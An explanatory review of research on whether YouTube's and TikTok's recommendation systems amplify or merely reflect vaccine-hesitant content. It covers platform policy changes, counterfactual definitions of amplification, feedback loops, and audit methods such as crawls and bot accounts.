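# Do video platforms' recommendation systems amplify or reflect polarized opinion about vaccines and health?

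## How video platforms choose videos, and why vaccines became the test case

YouTube and TikTok hold far more videos than anyone could look through, so both companies use software called a recommendation system, or recommender, to choose what each user sees. It works mainly by predicting what a user will watch or react to. Recommenders reach a very large public. *Engagement Trends in Online Vaccine Content* (Tizzani and Mejova, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 84% of American adults had used YouTube and about half used it daily.

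Since about 2018, critics have argued that recommendation systems lead viewers toward extreme or false material and so polarize opinion. Others respond that the systems mostly show people what they were already looking for. Vaccines became a standard test case partly because researchers can sort videos by whether they agree with health authorities on vaccine safety. Videos about taxes or immigration are harder to sort so clearly. Vaccination also has effects outside the platform, since low uptake can lead to outbreaks, which public health agencies count.

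### What a recommender optimises

A large recommender usually works in two steps. The first cuts millions of videos down to a few hundred candidates, using rough signals such as the topics a user has recently watched or the habits of people with similar histories. The second gives each candidate a score and sorts the list. In a much simplified form:

score = a × (expected watch time) + b × (probability of a like) + c × (probability of a share) − d × (probability of a dislike)

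Engineers set the weights a, b, c and d, and a statistical model estimates the other quantities from records of what users did before. If the model estimates that a viewer will watch four minutes of a paediatrician's talk on measles and seven minutes of a mother's story about her son falling ill after a vaccination, the mother's story ranks higher, everything else being equal. The formula doesn't take into account whether a video is about vaccines or who is right. If a recommender favours vaccine-hesitant videos (those that question or oppose vaccination), it is probably because they tend to have other qualities that raise their scores, such as emotional pull.

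The weights therefore matter a lot, and companies change them. YouTube wrote in a January 2019 blog post that viewers had grown tired of videos with misleading titles, so it had started ranking for "viewer satisfaction" instead of views, measured by likes, dislikes, surveys and "time well spent". It had made hundreds of changes to recommendations in the previous year. Users can also change their recommendations by deleting items from their watch and search histories, undoing likes or answering surveys, according to YouTube, which suggests that the system uses these signals.

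The model learns from records that are partly a product of its own earlier choices, which complicates nearly all research on the subject. Users can only watch videos they come across, and many of those came from the recommender. A long history of watching anti-vaccination videos may therefore reflect a settled taste, past recommendations, or both.

### Where it acts

How much the user contributes to the choice varies across a platform. In YouTube's search, the user types a query and the software ranks the results. The homepage appears before the user has asked for anything, so its ranking relies on the user's history. YouTube said in 2019 that its homepages showed more than 200 million different videos on any given day. The "watch next" list appears beside a playing video and depends strongly on that video. Its first entry, "Up Next", plays automatically when the video ends unless the user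 intervenes.

TikTok shows videos mainly through its For You feed, which plays one at a time. Users can keep watching or swipe to the next video, so they have little to choose between, and the company gets a reaction to every video it shows. Findings about one part of a platform may not apply to another, since a company can clean up its search results without changing its "Up Next" recommendations.

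### Polarization, hesitancy and misinformation

Arguments about vaccines online tend to conflate polarization, hesitancy and misinformation, though a study that measures one of them may reveal little about the others. A population is polarized when people cluster at opposite ends of opinion and few remain in between. Jubilee, an entertainment channel, staged such a split in a February 2019 video called "Pro-Vaccine vs Anti-Vaccine: Should Your Kids Get Vaccinated?", which drew 1.9 million views in two weeks. Vaccine hesitancy is an individual's reluctance or doubt about an available vaccine. A father who puts off his daughter's measles shot because he wants more certainty is hesitant even if he believes nothing false. Misinformation consists of false or misleading claims. YouTube's *Medical misinformation policy* lists the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism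 first among its vaccine-safety examples.

A single video can contain both vaccine hesitancy and misinformation. BuzzFeed News' *YouTube Is Still Recommending Medical Misinformation, Despite Lawmakers’ Concerns* described a testimonial by a mother named Shanna Cartmell, who expressed hesitancy by asking parents whether they could be completely sure that their child would be safe. She had stopped vaccinating after reading that leukemia is a side effect of vaccination, which is misinformation. A platform could remove every such claim about leukemia without reducing the doubt. More hesitancy also doesn't have to mean more polarization, because a whole population could become doubtful together and its members would agree.

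### The rabbit-hole charge

The ideas of the "filter bubble" and the "rabbit hole" shaped criticism of recommendation systems. Eli Pariser, an internet activist, popularized the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book. In a filter bubble, the feed keeps showing users more of what they already watch. In a rabbit hole, each recommendation is a little more extreme than the last. Someone can spend years in a filter bubble without becoming more extreme. A rabbit hole could affect even a viewer with no watch history.

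The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci brought the rabbit-hole charge to a wide readership in a March 2018 New York Times column about YouTube. BuzzFeed News and The Atlantic then reported that users who started with harmless news or entertainment clips were eventually recommended fringe or conspiracy videos, according to MediaPost's *YouTube Tries To Reduce Spread of 'Borderline Content,' Misinformation* (2019). On January 24, 2019, BuzzFeed News published a long article about YouTube's "Up Next" recommendations. Kelleher (2019) pointed out in *Up Next* that YouTube announced the next day that it would change its recommendations.

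A measles outbreak centred on the Pacific Northwest turned criticism of recommendation systems toward vaccines. In February 2019 BuzzFeed News searched YouTube for phrases such as "should i vaccinate my kids" in fresh sessions with no viewing history, then followed the recommendations. On February 14, a professional medical source was the top result in a little over two-thirds of the searches, and the next videos came from a popular entertainer-doctor. Four days later, all 16 of the reporters' searches led to anti-vaccination videos, even when the first video came from the Mayo Clinic. All 16 eventually reached VAXXED TV, a channel that promotes a film by the anti-vaccination activist Andrew Wakefield. In 25 further tests on February 19 and 20, VAXXED TV did not appear, and the entertainment videos returned.

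The swing is probably the most instructive part of these tests, because a reporter who stopped on the 14th would have had a mild story and one who worked only on the 18th would have had an alarming one. The tests recorded what YouTube offered to a session with no viewing history, so they could not establish how many parents followed the same recommendations.

The article also quoted Renee DiResta, a researcher of online propaganda, who offered a rival explanation, an "asymmetry of passion". Parents who believe that a vaccine harmed their child make emotional, personal videos about it, the kind that do well on YouTube. BuzzFeed News added that no comparable community of ordinary people makes videos in favour of vaccines. If this is right, part of the tilt is already in the supply of videos before any software ranks them.

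Representative Adam Schiff of California wrote to Google that YouTube was "surfacing and recommending messages that discourage parents from vaccinating their children". Frank Pallone, who chaired the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, called the recommendations "unconscionable" and promised to raise them at a hearing on the outbreak. Facebook, which had received a similar letter, said within days that it would limit health misinformation.

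Measles has kept the question open since then. Tizzani and Mejova cite 1,431 American cases and three deaths by September 2025, in the largest outbreak since the country eliminated the disease in 2000. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Meta Quietly Restores Once-Banned Anti-Vaccine Group as US Loses Measles-Free Status* reported that Meta had let the group Children's Health Defense back onto Facebook and Instagram.

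### What the platforms changed, and when

Tests of YouTube from 2018 and 2022 examined different systems under different rules, so the date of each study matters when interpreting its results.

On January 25, 2019, YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and false claims about the September 11 attacks; it did not mention vaccines among them. The change would begin in the United States, and YouTube said it would affect less than 1% of its content. The videos would stay available and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to people who subscribed to the channels that posted them.

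According to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019), views of this material from recommendations had dropped by over 50% in the United States by June. In December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* put the drop at 70%, this time in watch time from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. That figure compared four weeks in September and October with January, and YouTube made more than 30 separate changes in between. Outside evaluators now rated sample videos, with up to nine evaluators per video and doctors advising on medical treatments, and YouTube trained its models on the evaluators' consensus. For vaccine searches, it aimed to bring up videos from experts such as public health institutions. It also placed panels with basic scientific information under videos urging people to skip the MMR vaccine.

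The company produced these figures itself and used its own models to decide which videos count as borderline. Neither the figures nor the category is specific to vaccines. The figures also exclude views from search and subscriptions, so total viewing of borderline videos may have fallen by much less. Still, viewers' tastes are unlikely to have changed that much in nine months, so the drop is decent evidence that ranking had been responsible for a large part of the traffic the figures cover.

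YouTube then began banning vaccine claims outright. In October 2020 it banned videos about COVID-19 vaccination that contradicted the World Health Organization (WHO), according to TechRadar's *YouTube is finally removing vaccine misinformation videos*. On September 29, 2021, YouTube (2021) extended its rules to all vaccines that health authorities have approved and currently administer. In 2023 the company sorted its medical rules into prevention, treatment and denial, as Manila Bulletin's *YouTube updates medical misinformation guidelines* reported, and ended several of its COVID-19 policies.

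YouTube loosened its rules further. In December 2024 its *Medical misinformation policy* still referred to WHO guidance and included a category for denial. By June 2026 YouTube had removed both and retired its remaining standalone COVID-19 rules, citing the "reduced burden of disease". It still prohibits claims that approved vaccines cause autism, infertility or death, that they do nothing to reduce severe illness, or that they contain tracking devices. Congressional proceedings and campaign speeches are exempt, among other exceptions. People may also describe their own or their family's experience of vaccination, provided the channel does not repeatedly promote misinformation. This last exception covers many of the kinds of videos that alarmed reporters in 2019.

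YouTube now bases its rules on guidance from local health authorities and warns that the rules may change when the guidance does. In the United States, this ties the rules to a government that is reconsidering vaccines. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care Could Shape Public* (2026) reported in November on a new federal health department initiative to expand research into possible vaccine injuries, and on medical organizations that questioned how the public would respond.

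TikTok has a similar middle category. Its rules of September 13, 2025, reproduced in its *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), call for removing health misinformation that could cause significant harm. They give vaccine effectiveness as an example, under the heading of discouraging professional care for life-threatening conditions. TikTok leaves up misinformation that could do moderate harm but keeps it out of the For You feed. It does the same with conspiracy theories that blame powerful institutions and with selective use of scientific data to reach a conclusion contrary to the study's own findings. Personal medical stories are allowed if they neither promote misinformation nor discourage care. TikTok also sends videos that reach high view counts back to human moderators, whose review can end a video's spread.

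Results from American TikTok feeds before 2026 may not describe the feed that Americans have now. A new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over the US service on January 22, 2026. According to Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, its mandate includes securing the algorithm. Four months later, Markey (2026) complained in *Letter to TikTok USDS* that the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards against manipulation of the algorithm. In August 2026, TikTok posted a notice on its *Community Guidelines* (2026) that a revised version would apply from September 24.

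### Counting the most viewed videos

Long before most of these rules existed, researchers used a simpler method to study vaccines on YouTube. They searched for the topic, sorted by views and coded the top results. The best-known result comes from Basch and colleagues, who examined the 87 most viewed videos on vaccine safety. Tizzani and Mejova report that 57 of them (65.5%) discouraged vaccination. The method remained common. Basch, Basch and colleagues (2021), in *YouTube Videos and Informed Decision-Making About COVID-19 Vaccination*, took the 100 most viewed results for "coronavirus vaccination" in July 2020 and again in December, and *YouTube as a Source of Influenza Vaccine Information in Spanish* describes sampling the top 100 videos as an accepted procedure.

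The 65.5% figure does not show whether YouTube's recommender amplified opposition to vaccines or reflected what viewers chose to watch. Suppose two versions of YouTube each hold the same 1,000 vaccine videos, of which 300 discourage vaccination. In the first, the software shows every video equally often, and people click on the discouraging ones three times as readily. In the second, people click on all videos at the same rate, and the software shows the discouraging ones three times as often. The first reflects viewers' demand and the second creates an imbalance they did not ask for, but both produce the same view counts and the same top 87 videos, so coding those videos more carefully would not distinguish the two. View counts on the real YouTube are even harder to interpret, because clicks affect the ranking and the counts include views that came from search or from links on other sites.

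The supply of videos matters as well. The study by Basch and colleagues gives the share of discouraging videos among the most viewed, but not among all the vaccine videos then on YouTube. Results can also differ greatly with the subject of the search. Among 97 videos on human papillomavirus (HPV) infection, oral lesions and vaccination, *HPV-Related Oral Lesions* found that 79% encouraged vaccination and 3% discouraged it. Clinicians presumably make many of the videos on oral lesions, and frightened parents make few.

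Lists from different years are also hard to compare because older videos have had longer to collect views, and videos that YouTube has removed drop out of the ranking. The measure is changing too, since YouTube announced in August 2026 that it would change how it counts views, according to Mendez (2026), in *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop*.

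## What it means to amplify an opinion rather than reflect it

Amplification is a difference between two outcomes, and a view count records only one of them. Suppose that a mother, Dana, watches six vaccine-hesitant videos on YouTube in a month. Anyone who says that YouTube amplified them is claiming that she would have watched fewer if the site had chosen videos in some other way. Anyone who says that YouTube reflected her interests is claiming that she would have watched about six regardless. For a single viewer:

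effect of the recommender = (hesitant videos she watches with the actual recommender) − (hesitant videos she would have watched with the baseline)

The baseline is whichever alternative the speaker has in mind, such as a YouTube with a search box and no recommendations. Dana watched six hesitant videos on YouTube with recommendations. If she would have watched two under the baseline, the effect is four, which is amplification. If she would have watched six, the effect is zero and YouTube reflected her demand. If she would have watched nine, the effect is minus three and the recommender dampened her hesitant viewing, even if it suggested all six videos she watched.

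Some researchers divide one outcome by the other instead of subtracting, which can make an effect look larger or smaller. A viewer who goes from one vaccine-hesitant video to two has doubled her viewing with one extra video, while a viewer who goes from 50 to 60 has increased hers by only 20% but watched ten more.

Dana lives through the month once, with the recommender running, so nobody can observe the figure for the same month without it. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, describe this problem as having no parallel world to visit. Counting clicks on recommendations does not solve it. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, describe an Amazon shopper who looks at winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. The shopper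 may have already wanted a hat and would have searched for one a minute later. This is called correlated demand. It is probably common with vaccine videos, since a parent who worries about one vaccine is likely to worry about another.

Researchers therefore need a stand-in for the missing outcome, such as a similar viewer, a program that imitates a viewer, or a randomly chosen group with a different feed.

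### Posted, shown, watched, expressed, believed

Dana's six videos are the ones she watched, but a researcher could count at an earlier or later stage. Someone posts a video, the recommender shows it to people, some of them watch it, a few express a stance by liking it or commenting, and some come to believe it. The same subtraction works at each stage, but the results can differ.

The clearest demonstration comes from politics. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. The algorithmic feed showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations toward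 conservative views on policy and current events. Their party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change detectably. So the algorithm amplified the conservative content people were shown, but it had only a small effect on some of their opinions and no detectable effect on others.

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study on a site built to resemble YouTube. More slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes in the short term.

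Recommenders also affect the "posted" link, because people make more of the kinds of videos that find an audience. A clinic may stop filming talks that get only 300 views, while a mother whose testimonial gets 300,000 may well record another. At the "expressed" link, the few viewers who comment are self-selected, and their stance can be a poor guide to what they watched.

### One recommender, three verdicts

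Whether a recommender amplifies an opinion depends on the baseline, as an invented example shows. On one platform, 20% of vaccine videos are hesitant, compared with 10% of those the recommender shows and 5% of those in search results. When one viewer, Marcus, chooses vaccine videos on his own, mostly from links that friends send him, 30% are hesitant.

Whether the recommender amplifies hesitant content depends on the baseline. It shows hesitant content at half its share of the supply, twice its share of search results, and a third of the share Marcus would choose himself. The recommender therefore dampens hesitant content relative to the supply and to Marcus's choices, but amplifies it relative to search. A critic and a company spokesman could quote different comparisons without either of them lying.

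The 10% is the share of hesitant videos the recommender shows Marcus, and the 30% is the share he watches, so the two are not directly comparable. If he clicks on hesitant videos three times as readily as on others, a list with 10% hesitant videos leads to 25% of his viewing being hesitant (0.1 × 3, divided by 0.1 × 3 + 0.9), which is only slightly below 30%. The number of videos he watches also matters. Suppose Marcus would have watched ten vaccine videos in a month unaided, three of them hesitant, and the recommender keeps him on the site for 40. At 25%, ten of those are hesitant. His viewing has become slightly less hesitant on average, but he has watched more than three times as many hesitant videos.

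### The baselines researchers use

The best-known baseline is a chronological feed of posts from the accounts a user follows. When Twitter introduced personalized ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the old feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared how many people in each group came across a party's tweets. On their scale, 0% means users of both feeds were equally likely to see them, and 100% means users of the ranked feed were twice as likely. Canada's Conservatives scored 167% and its Liberals 43%. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) instead subtracts the number of an author's tweets in the chronological feed from the number in the ranked one. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) applies the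 comparison to 1,120 synthetic accounts on X and puts amplification of political content at 14.2%.

A chronological baseline assumes that the accounts people follow reflect their own wishes. It isn't neutral either. In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) point out that it rewards accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. They say a YouTube feed of every new upload would be essentially useless. They think the idea makes more sense for TikTok, which has a central feed and accounts to follow. But most TikTok views come from people who don't follow the creator, so a feed limited to followed accounts would almost be a different product.

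Other baselines compare one account with another, or with itself at an earlier time. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares what X shows left-leaning or right-leaning test accounts with what it shows politically balanced ones. This method detects personalization but misses any tilt that reaches all the accounts equally, because the comparison cancels it out. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) gives bot accounts (accounts run by programs) fixed interests, and its baseline is the share of videos matching those interests before the feed has adapted. This treats TikTok's initial selection as neutral, although TikTok chose those videos too. A feed that learned to show a keen cook more cooking videos would also count as amplifying cooking. The method is a fair measure of how fast a feed responds, but it can't show whether the cook would have found the videos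 anyway.

Several researchers measure amplification against the viewer's own taste. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares recommendations with users' histories for items that carry content warnings, such as one for blood and gore. Personalized recommenders offered fewer such items than the histories contained. Simple systems that recommended popular or random items amplified them most, so switching off personalization may show some people more of what they would rather avoid. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), by Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, uses what a real person went on to watch as the baseline. This assumes that the person's viewing path shows their preferences, even though it may include recommended videos.

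Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, compare what a user consumes with what they would choose freely from the whole catalogue. If 25% of the free choices would be left-wing but 50% of actual consumption is, the recommender has amplified left-wing content. This calculation requires knowing how much the user values every item, which is possible only in a simulation. In their simulation, the same recommender favoured fringe material for users who clicked at random and dampened it for users who followed their tastes.

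Liu and colleagues compared a recommender that offered three videos on the viewer's side and one against with one that offered two of each. An even split is a reasonable midpoint for the issues they studied, gun control and the minimum wage, but it would be an odd one for vaccines. On the invented platform, where 20% of vaccine videos are hesitant, an even split would make hesitant videos 50% of vaccine recommendations.

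The philosopher Lazar (2024), in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, doubts that anyone can identify the right baseline for measuring amplification. If the baseline is a post on a private server, he suggests, a platform amplifies everything on it. He proposes a scale from zero to one that depends on how many users' shortlists include a post and how high it ranks on them. A platform could calculate this score from its own records. But a video that tops the shortlists of 10,000 people would get the same score whether or not they were looking for it, and that difference separates reflection from amplification.

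No baseline is neutral, so it makes sense to choose the one that fits the decision or claim at issue. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a recommender that does not profile the user, so a European regulator would want to compare the usual feed with that one. The most relevant baseline for the claim that recommenders add to division over vaccines is what the same people would have watched without recommendations.

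### Hard cases

Suppose a woman searches YouTube for "vaccine injuries", watches a video, and then watches three similar ones recommended beside it. According to Stray and colleagues, one common use of "amplification" covers only what people did not ask for, and a bill in the US Congress would have exempted algorithms that process information a user "specifically searches for". But her query doesn't reveal whether she fears injuries or wants to know how rare they are. Her intention is not decisive under the counterfactual definition, which compares what she watched with what she would have watched without the recommendations. If she would have found and watched the same four videos through her own searches, YouTube reflected her demand. If she would have stopped after the first, recommending the other three was amplification, even though she began the search herself.

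A father on TikTok might see one vaccine-hesitant video in his feed and swipe past it after two seconds. If he would not otherwise have come across it, TikTok amplified his exposure to the video but hardly increased his viewing of it. Huszár and colleagues counted a tweet as encountered once half of it had been visible for half a second, and by a similar rule his two seconds would count. They would barely change a measure of watch time. Swiping may also affect what he sees later, if TikTok treats it as a sign of disinterest. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) show mathematically that users aware of a recommender's influence can limit unwanted shifts in their opinions by consuming less of what it offers.

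A feed that gives everyone what they want is harder to classify. Suppose 200 of 1,000 viewers want only vaccine-hesitant videos and the other 800 want none. One feed shows everyone a mix that is 20% hesitant. Another sorts viewers, showing the 200 only hesitant videos and the 800 none. If everyone watches equally, hesitant videos make up 20% of all viewing under both feeds. Compared with what each viewer would choose, the sorted feed amplifies nothing. Compared with the mixed feed, it multiplies hesitant content by five for the 200 and removes it for the 800, so the average effect is zero even though exposure is divided as sharply as possible. A study that reports only an average could therefore miss the kind of change people mean by polarization.

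A narrow feed is not always a problem, though. Akpinar and colleagues mention an Instagram user who watches only dog videos even when Instagram suggests other kinds.

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, tried to measure division across a whole population. They fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022, with separate settings for what users see and how they respond. Switching the simulated users to a chronological feed made the audiences of different accounts overlap more. Simulated misinformation warnings and accuracy reminders left the separation between audiences almost unchanged. An experiment that measures people one at a time would not detect changes in overlap. The result is only moderately strong, because the model's monthly separation figures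 correlate only loosely with the real ones (0.61) and tend to be too high.

Sometimes a recommender has helped create the preferences it now serves. In the X experiment, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one began to follow more conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. People already on the algorithmic feed who turned it off showed no significant change in their views. Someone who tested only switching it off would conclude that the algorithm had no effect, though it may have had one earlier. Gauthier and colleagues caution that the two groups had chosen their original feeds and may differ in ways the survey did not capture.

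A baseline of YouTube without recommendations needs a starting date. Suppose a woman subscribed to a vaccine-hesitant channel in 2018 because YouTube played it automatically after a cooking video, and she now goes straight to the channel. Her viewing counts as reflection if the baseline removes recommendations from today, but as amplification if it removes them from 2018.

### The feedback loop

YouTube also uses her visits to the channel to train its recommender, whose suggestions then influence what she watches next. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues call this cycle a feedback loop in *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026).

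Marcus clicks on hesitant videos three times as readily as on others. If his taste never changes and each new list copies the mix of videos he watched last time, an opening list that is 10% hesitant leads to viewing that is 25% hesitant. The next list is then 25% hesitant and he watches 50%, followed by 75% and 90% in the next two rounds. A researcher who saw only his viewing history would probably think he was growing steadily more committed, although only the lists had changed. By the second round he also watches more than the 30% he would have picked unaided, so a recommender that moderated his viewing at first now amplifies hesitant content for him. Real recommenders use many other signals and would not copy his history this crudely.

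Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, call the underlying problem algorithmic confounding. A user's preferences affect both what the recommender offers and what the user picks, so records of those choices mix the two effects. In their simulations, 100 users with fixed preferences chose among items while recommenders trained on those choices. The users' behaviour became more alike, but they got no more value from what they consumed. Because their preferences were fixed, the recommenders must have caused the convergence.

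Feedback loops do not always narrow what people consume. In some of the simulations in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), feedback made users' consumption less uniform. The apparent effect can also depend on whether researchers compare users at one point in time or follow them over time. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated shoppers and music listeners, starting from real Amazon and Last.fm records. At the end of the simulation, users who took more of their choices from the recommender appeared to have more varied consumption than users who took fewer. But when the researchers held that reliance constant and followed users over time, variety fell with every recommender they tried.

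These are all simulations, and none of them concerns vaccine videos.

### What each kind of study can compare

Observational studies record what happens without changing anything. Some use browsing panels, groups of people who let researchers log the pages and videos they visit. Panels capture real behaviour, and researchers can use them to compare viewers with each other or follow one viewer over months. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that such data contain what people clicked on but not what YouTube offered them, so a recommender could push extreme videos that viewers ignore without this appearing in the data. The data also don't show what the same viewers would have watched without recommendations. Causal conclusions therefore depend on identification, meaning some feature of the data that separates the recommender's influence from the viewer's own demand.

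Public view counts are even weaker evidence. In *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, Ibrahim and Girmay (2026) checked the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour to find out whether TikTok suppressed one side of several political disputes. They write that only the company's logs could separate TikTok's distribution from viewers' behaviour in such counts. When they treated tens of thousands of hourly readings as independent, the gap between the sides had odds of less than one in 10^140 of arising by chance. When they compared accounts instead, the gap vanished. Vaccine research runs the same risk, because a hundred videos from one anti-vaccination channel are closer to a single observation than to a hundred.

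An audit tests a recommender by recording what it shows to chosen accounts or searches. Auditors see the recommendations directly and can measure the effect of changing one thing, such as an account's viewing history. They can't observe viewers' beliefs, and a bot that always clicks the first suggestion doesn't behave like a real parent. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a common criticism is that recommenders reflect preferences learned from many users, so an audit that does not control for user behaviour cannot establish amplification. If an audit found that 40% of recommendations after a vaccine video were vaccine-hesitant, it would still be unclear whether viewers choosing for themselves would have watched fewer such videos or more.

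A randomized experiment comes closest to supplying the missing outcome. Researchers assign people to different feeds by chance, so the groups should be alike on average in everything else, and one group's outcomes can approximate what would have happened to the other. The experiment estimates an average effect, not the effect on Dana or Marcus, and it can measure effects on belief. However, outsiders rarely control a platform's feed. Gauthier and colleagues could work without X's help because X let users choose between two feeds. Liu and colleagues built their own site, which gave them control but made the setting less realistic.

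Even random assignment doesn't isolate people from a recommender that everyone else is using. Huszár and colleagues point out that Twitter users on the chronological feed still saw tweets shared by people on the ranked feed, so their figures probably understate the effect of personalization. Earlier recommendations may also have shaped participants' habits before such an experiment begins, and a few weeks with a different feed may not undo those habits.

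## What YouTube recommends around vaccine videos

Researchers outside YouTube cannot turn off recommendations for some users and compare them with the rest, so most audit the recommender by recording what it offers to chosen accounts. Several teams did this for vaccines and COVID-19 between 2019 and 2023. Most found that YouTube offered few anti-vaccine videos to accounts that had shown no interest in them. Accounts that had played dozens of such videos usually got more, though seldom more than one or two in a list of ten.

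### How auditors collect recommendations

A crawl maps the network of videos linked by YouTube's recommendations. Researchers choose some starting videos, often the top results of a search, and a program collects the recommendations YouTube gives beside each one. The program then does the same for every recommended video, and so on to a fixed depth. People label the videos by stance and count how often recommendations connect one stance to another. Many crawls use YouTube's application programming interface (API), which lets programmers request data. The recommendations it returns don't take any viewer's history into account.

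A bot audit also tests the effect of watch history. A program signs in to a Google account the researchers created, plays a list of videos that all take one side, and saves the recommendations it gets along the way. Other accounts with the same age, gender and location play videos that take the opposite side or no side. If only the watch history differs, it explains any difference in the accounts' recommendations that is larger than ordinary noise.

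YouTube's recommendations vary considerably by chance. In a trial for *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) found that bots doing exactly the same things shared only about 70% of their recommended videos, so they ran ten bots for each topic. Earlier research had found that a search can affect the results of later searches for about 11 minutes, so the bots waited 20 minutes between queries.

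Auditors can also recruit volunteers and record what YouTube shows them. Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra (2023) did this for nine days in *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies*, looking for election misinformation. Volunteers have real viewing histories, including habits that nobody would think to program into a bot. But they differ from each other in so many ways that it is hard to say why their recommendations differ. Tomlein and colleagues add that volunteers are hard to keep active and that recording their pages raises privacy issues.

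An audit shows only what YouTube offers to an account that behaves in a particular way at a particular time, and when auditors compare two bots, the baseline is also a bot. Suppose a bot plays 40 anti-vaccine videos, and then one in ten of its recommendations is anti-vaccine. A mother who had watched the same 40 videos might ignore those recommendations, or she might search for several more anti-vaccine videos that evening whether or not YouTube recommended any. The audit doesn't measure how she would respond or how many people have a watch history like hers.

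### Starting from a search or from an anti-vaccine video

In 2020 Abul-Fottouh and colleagues published an analysis of the recommendation network around vaccine videos. According to Ng, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz (2023), in *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*, 64.75% of the videos in that network were pro-vaccine and 19.98% anti-vaccine, which leaves about 15% neutral. By contrast, Basch and colleagues had found that 65.5% of the most viewed videos on vaccine safety discouraged vaccination. Both results could have been true at the same time, because Basch and colleagues picked videos by view count, whereas a network of this kind gives a video with 300 views the same weight as one with three million.

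According to Tomlein and colleagues, Abul-Fottouh's team also found that YouTube was more likely to recommend anti-vaccine videos than pro-vaccine ones beside an anti-vaccine video, and the reverse beside a pro-vaccine video. Software that predicts what people will watch next could produce this pattern without any information about vaccines. It would connect two testimonials by parents, for example, because they share a vocabulary, a style and probably much of their audience. Still, the video a viewer starts from strongly affects which videos YouTube recommends.

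Tang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2021), in *“Down the Rabbit Hole” of Vaccine Misinformation on YouTube*, tested this with four networks collected through the API in November 2019. Two began with searches, one using phrases such as "vaccine saves lives" and the other using phrases such as "vaccine kills". At each step the program took six recommendations, roughly what fits on a computer screen, and it went three levels deep. The other two networks began with anti-vaccine videos, 16 about conspiracies and 8 featuring people who present themselves as experts. These represented a viewer who follows a link from another website or an email.

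The searches led to little anti-vaccine content. It made up 3 of the 41 vaccine videos (7%) in the network that began with pro-vaccine phrases and 5 of 40 (12.5%) in the network that began with anti-vaccine phrases. Even someone who searched for "vaccine kills" got mostly videos that favoured vaccination, many of them from government agencies and hospitals. In the network that began with conspiracy videos, 36 of the 70 vaccine videos (51%) were anti-vaccine, as were 25 of 40 (63%) in the network that began with the supposed experts.

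The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. If the networks include their own starting videos, as crawled networks normally do, then the researchers themselves chose up to 16 of the 36 anti-vaccine videos and up to 8 of the 25. Without those, the shares would be 37% and 53%. Most of the videos were also not about vaccines, so a viewer who clicked more or less at random would soon have been watching something else. Anti-vaccine videos made up about 7% of the conspiracy network, 5% of the expert network and 1% of the two search networks.

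Tang and colleagues also compared the odds that videos had a link to anti-vaccine content (the number with such a link divided by the number without). The odds for anti-vaccine videos were about 12 times as high as for other videos in the conspiracy network, and about 28 times as high in the expert network, with a margin of error from 10 to 97. For pro-vaccine videos the odds were 9 and 12 times as high, and Tang and colleagues concluded that these videos can also lead to anti-vaccine ones. That conclusion is doubtful, because their networks ignored the direction of each recommendation. If the program reached a Mayo Clinic talk from a conspiracy video, the talk counted as exposed to anti-vaccine content, although the recommendation led from the conspiracy video to the talk.

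### Accounts with a viewing history

Crawls of this kind leave out personalization, the subject of the filter-bubble charge. To study personalization, Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020), in *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, created more than 150 Google accounts in mid-2019, a few months after YouTube announced that it would recommend less borderline content. They covered five conspiracy-theory subjects: vaccines, the September 11 attacks, the moon landing, the flat earth and "chemtrails", the supposed chemicals in aircraft trails. Some accounts only searched. Others first played 20 popular videos in full, which all promoted a theory, all debunked it or all stayed neutral.

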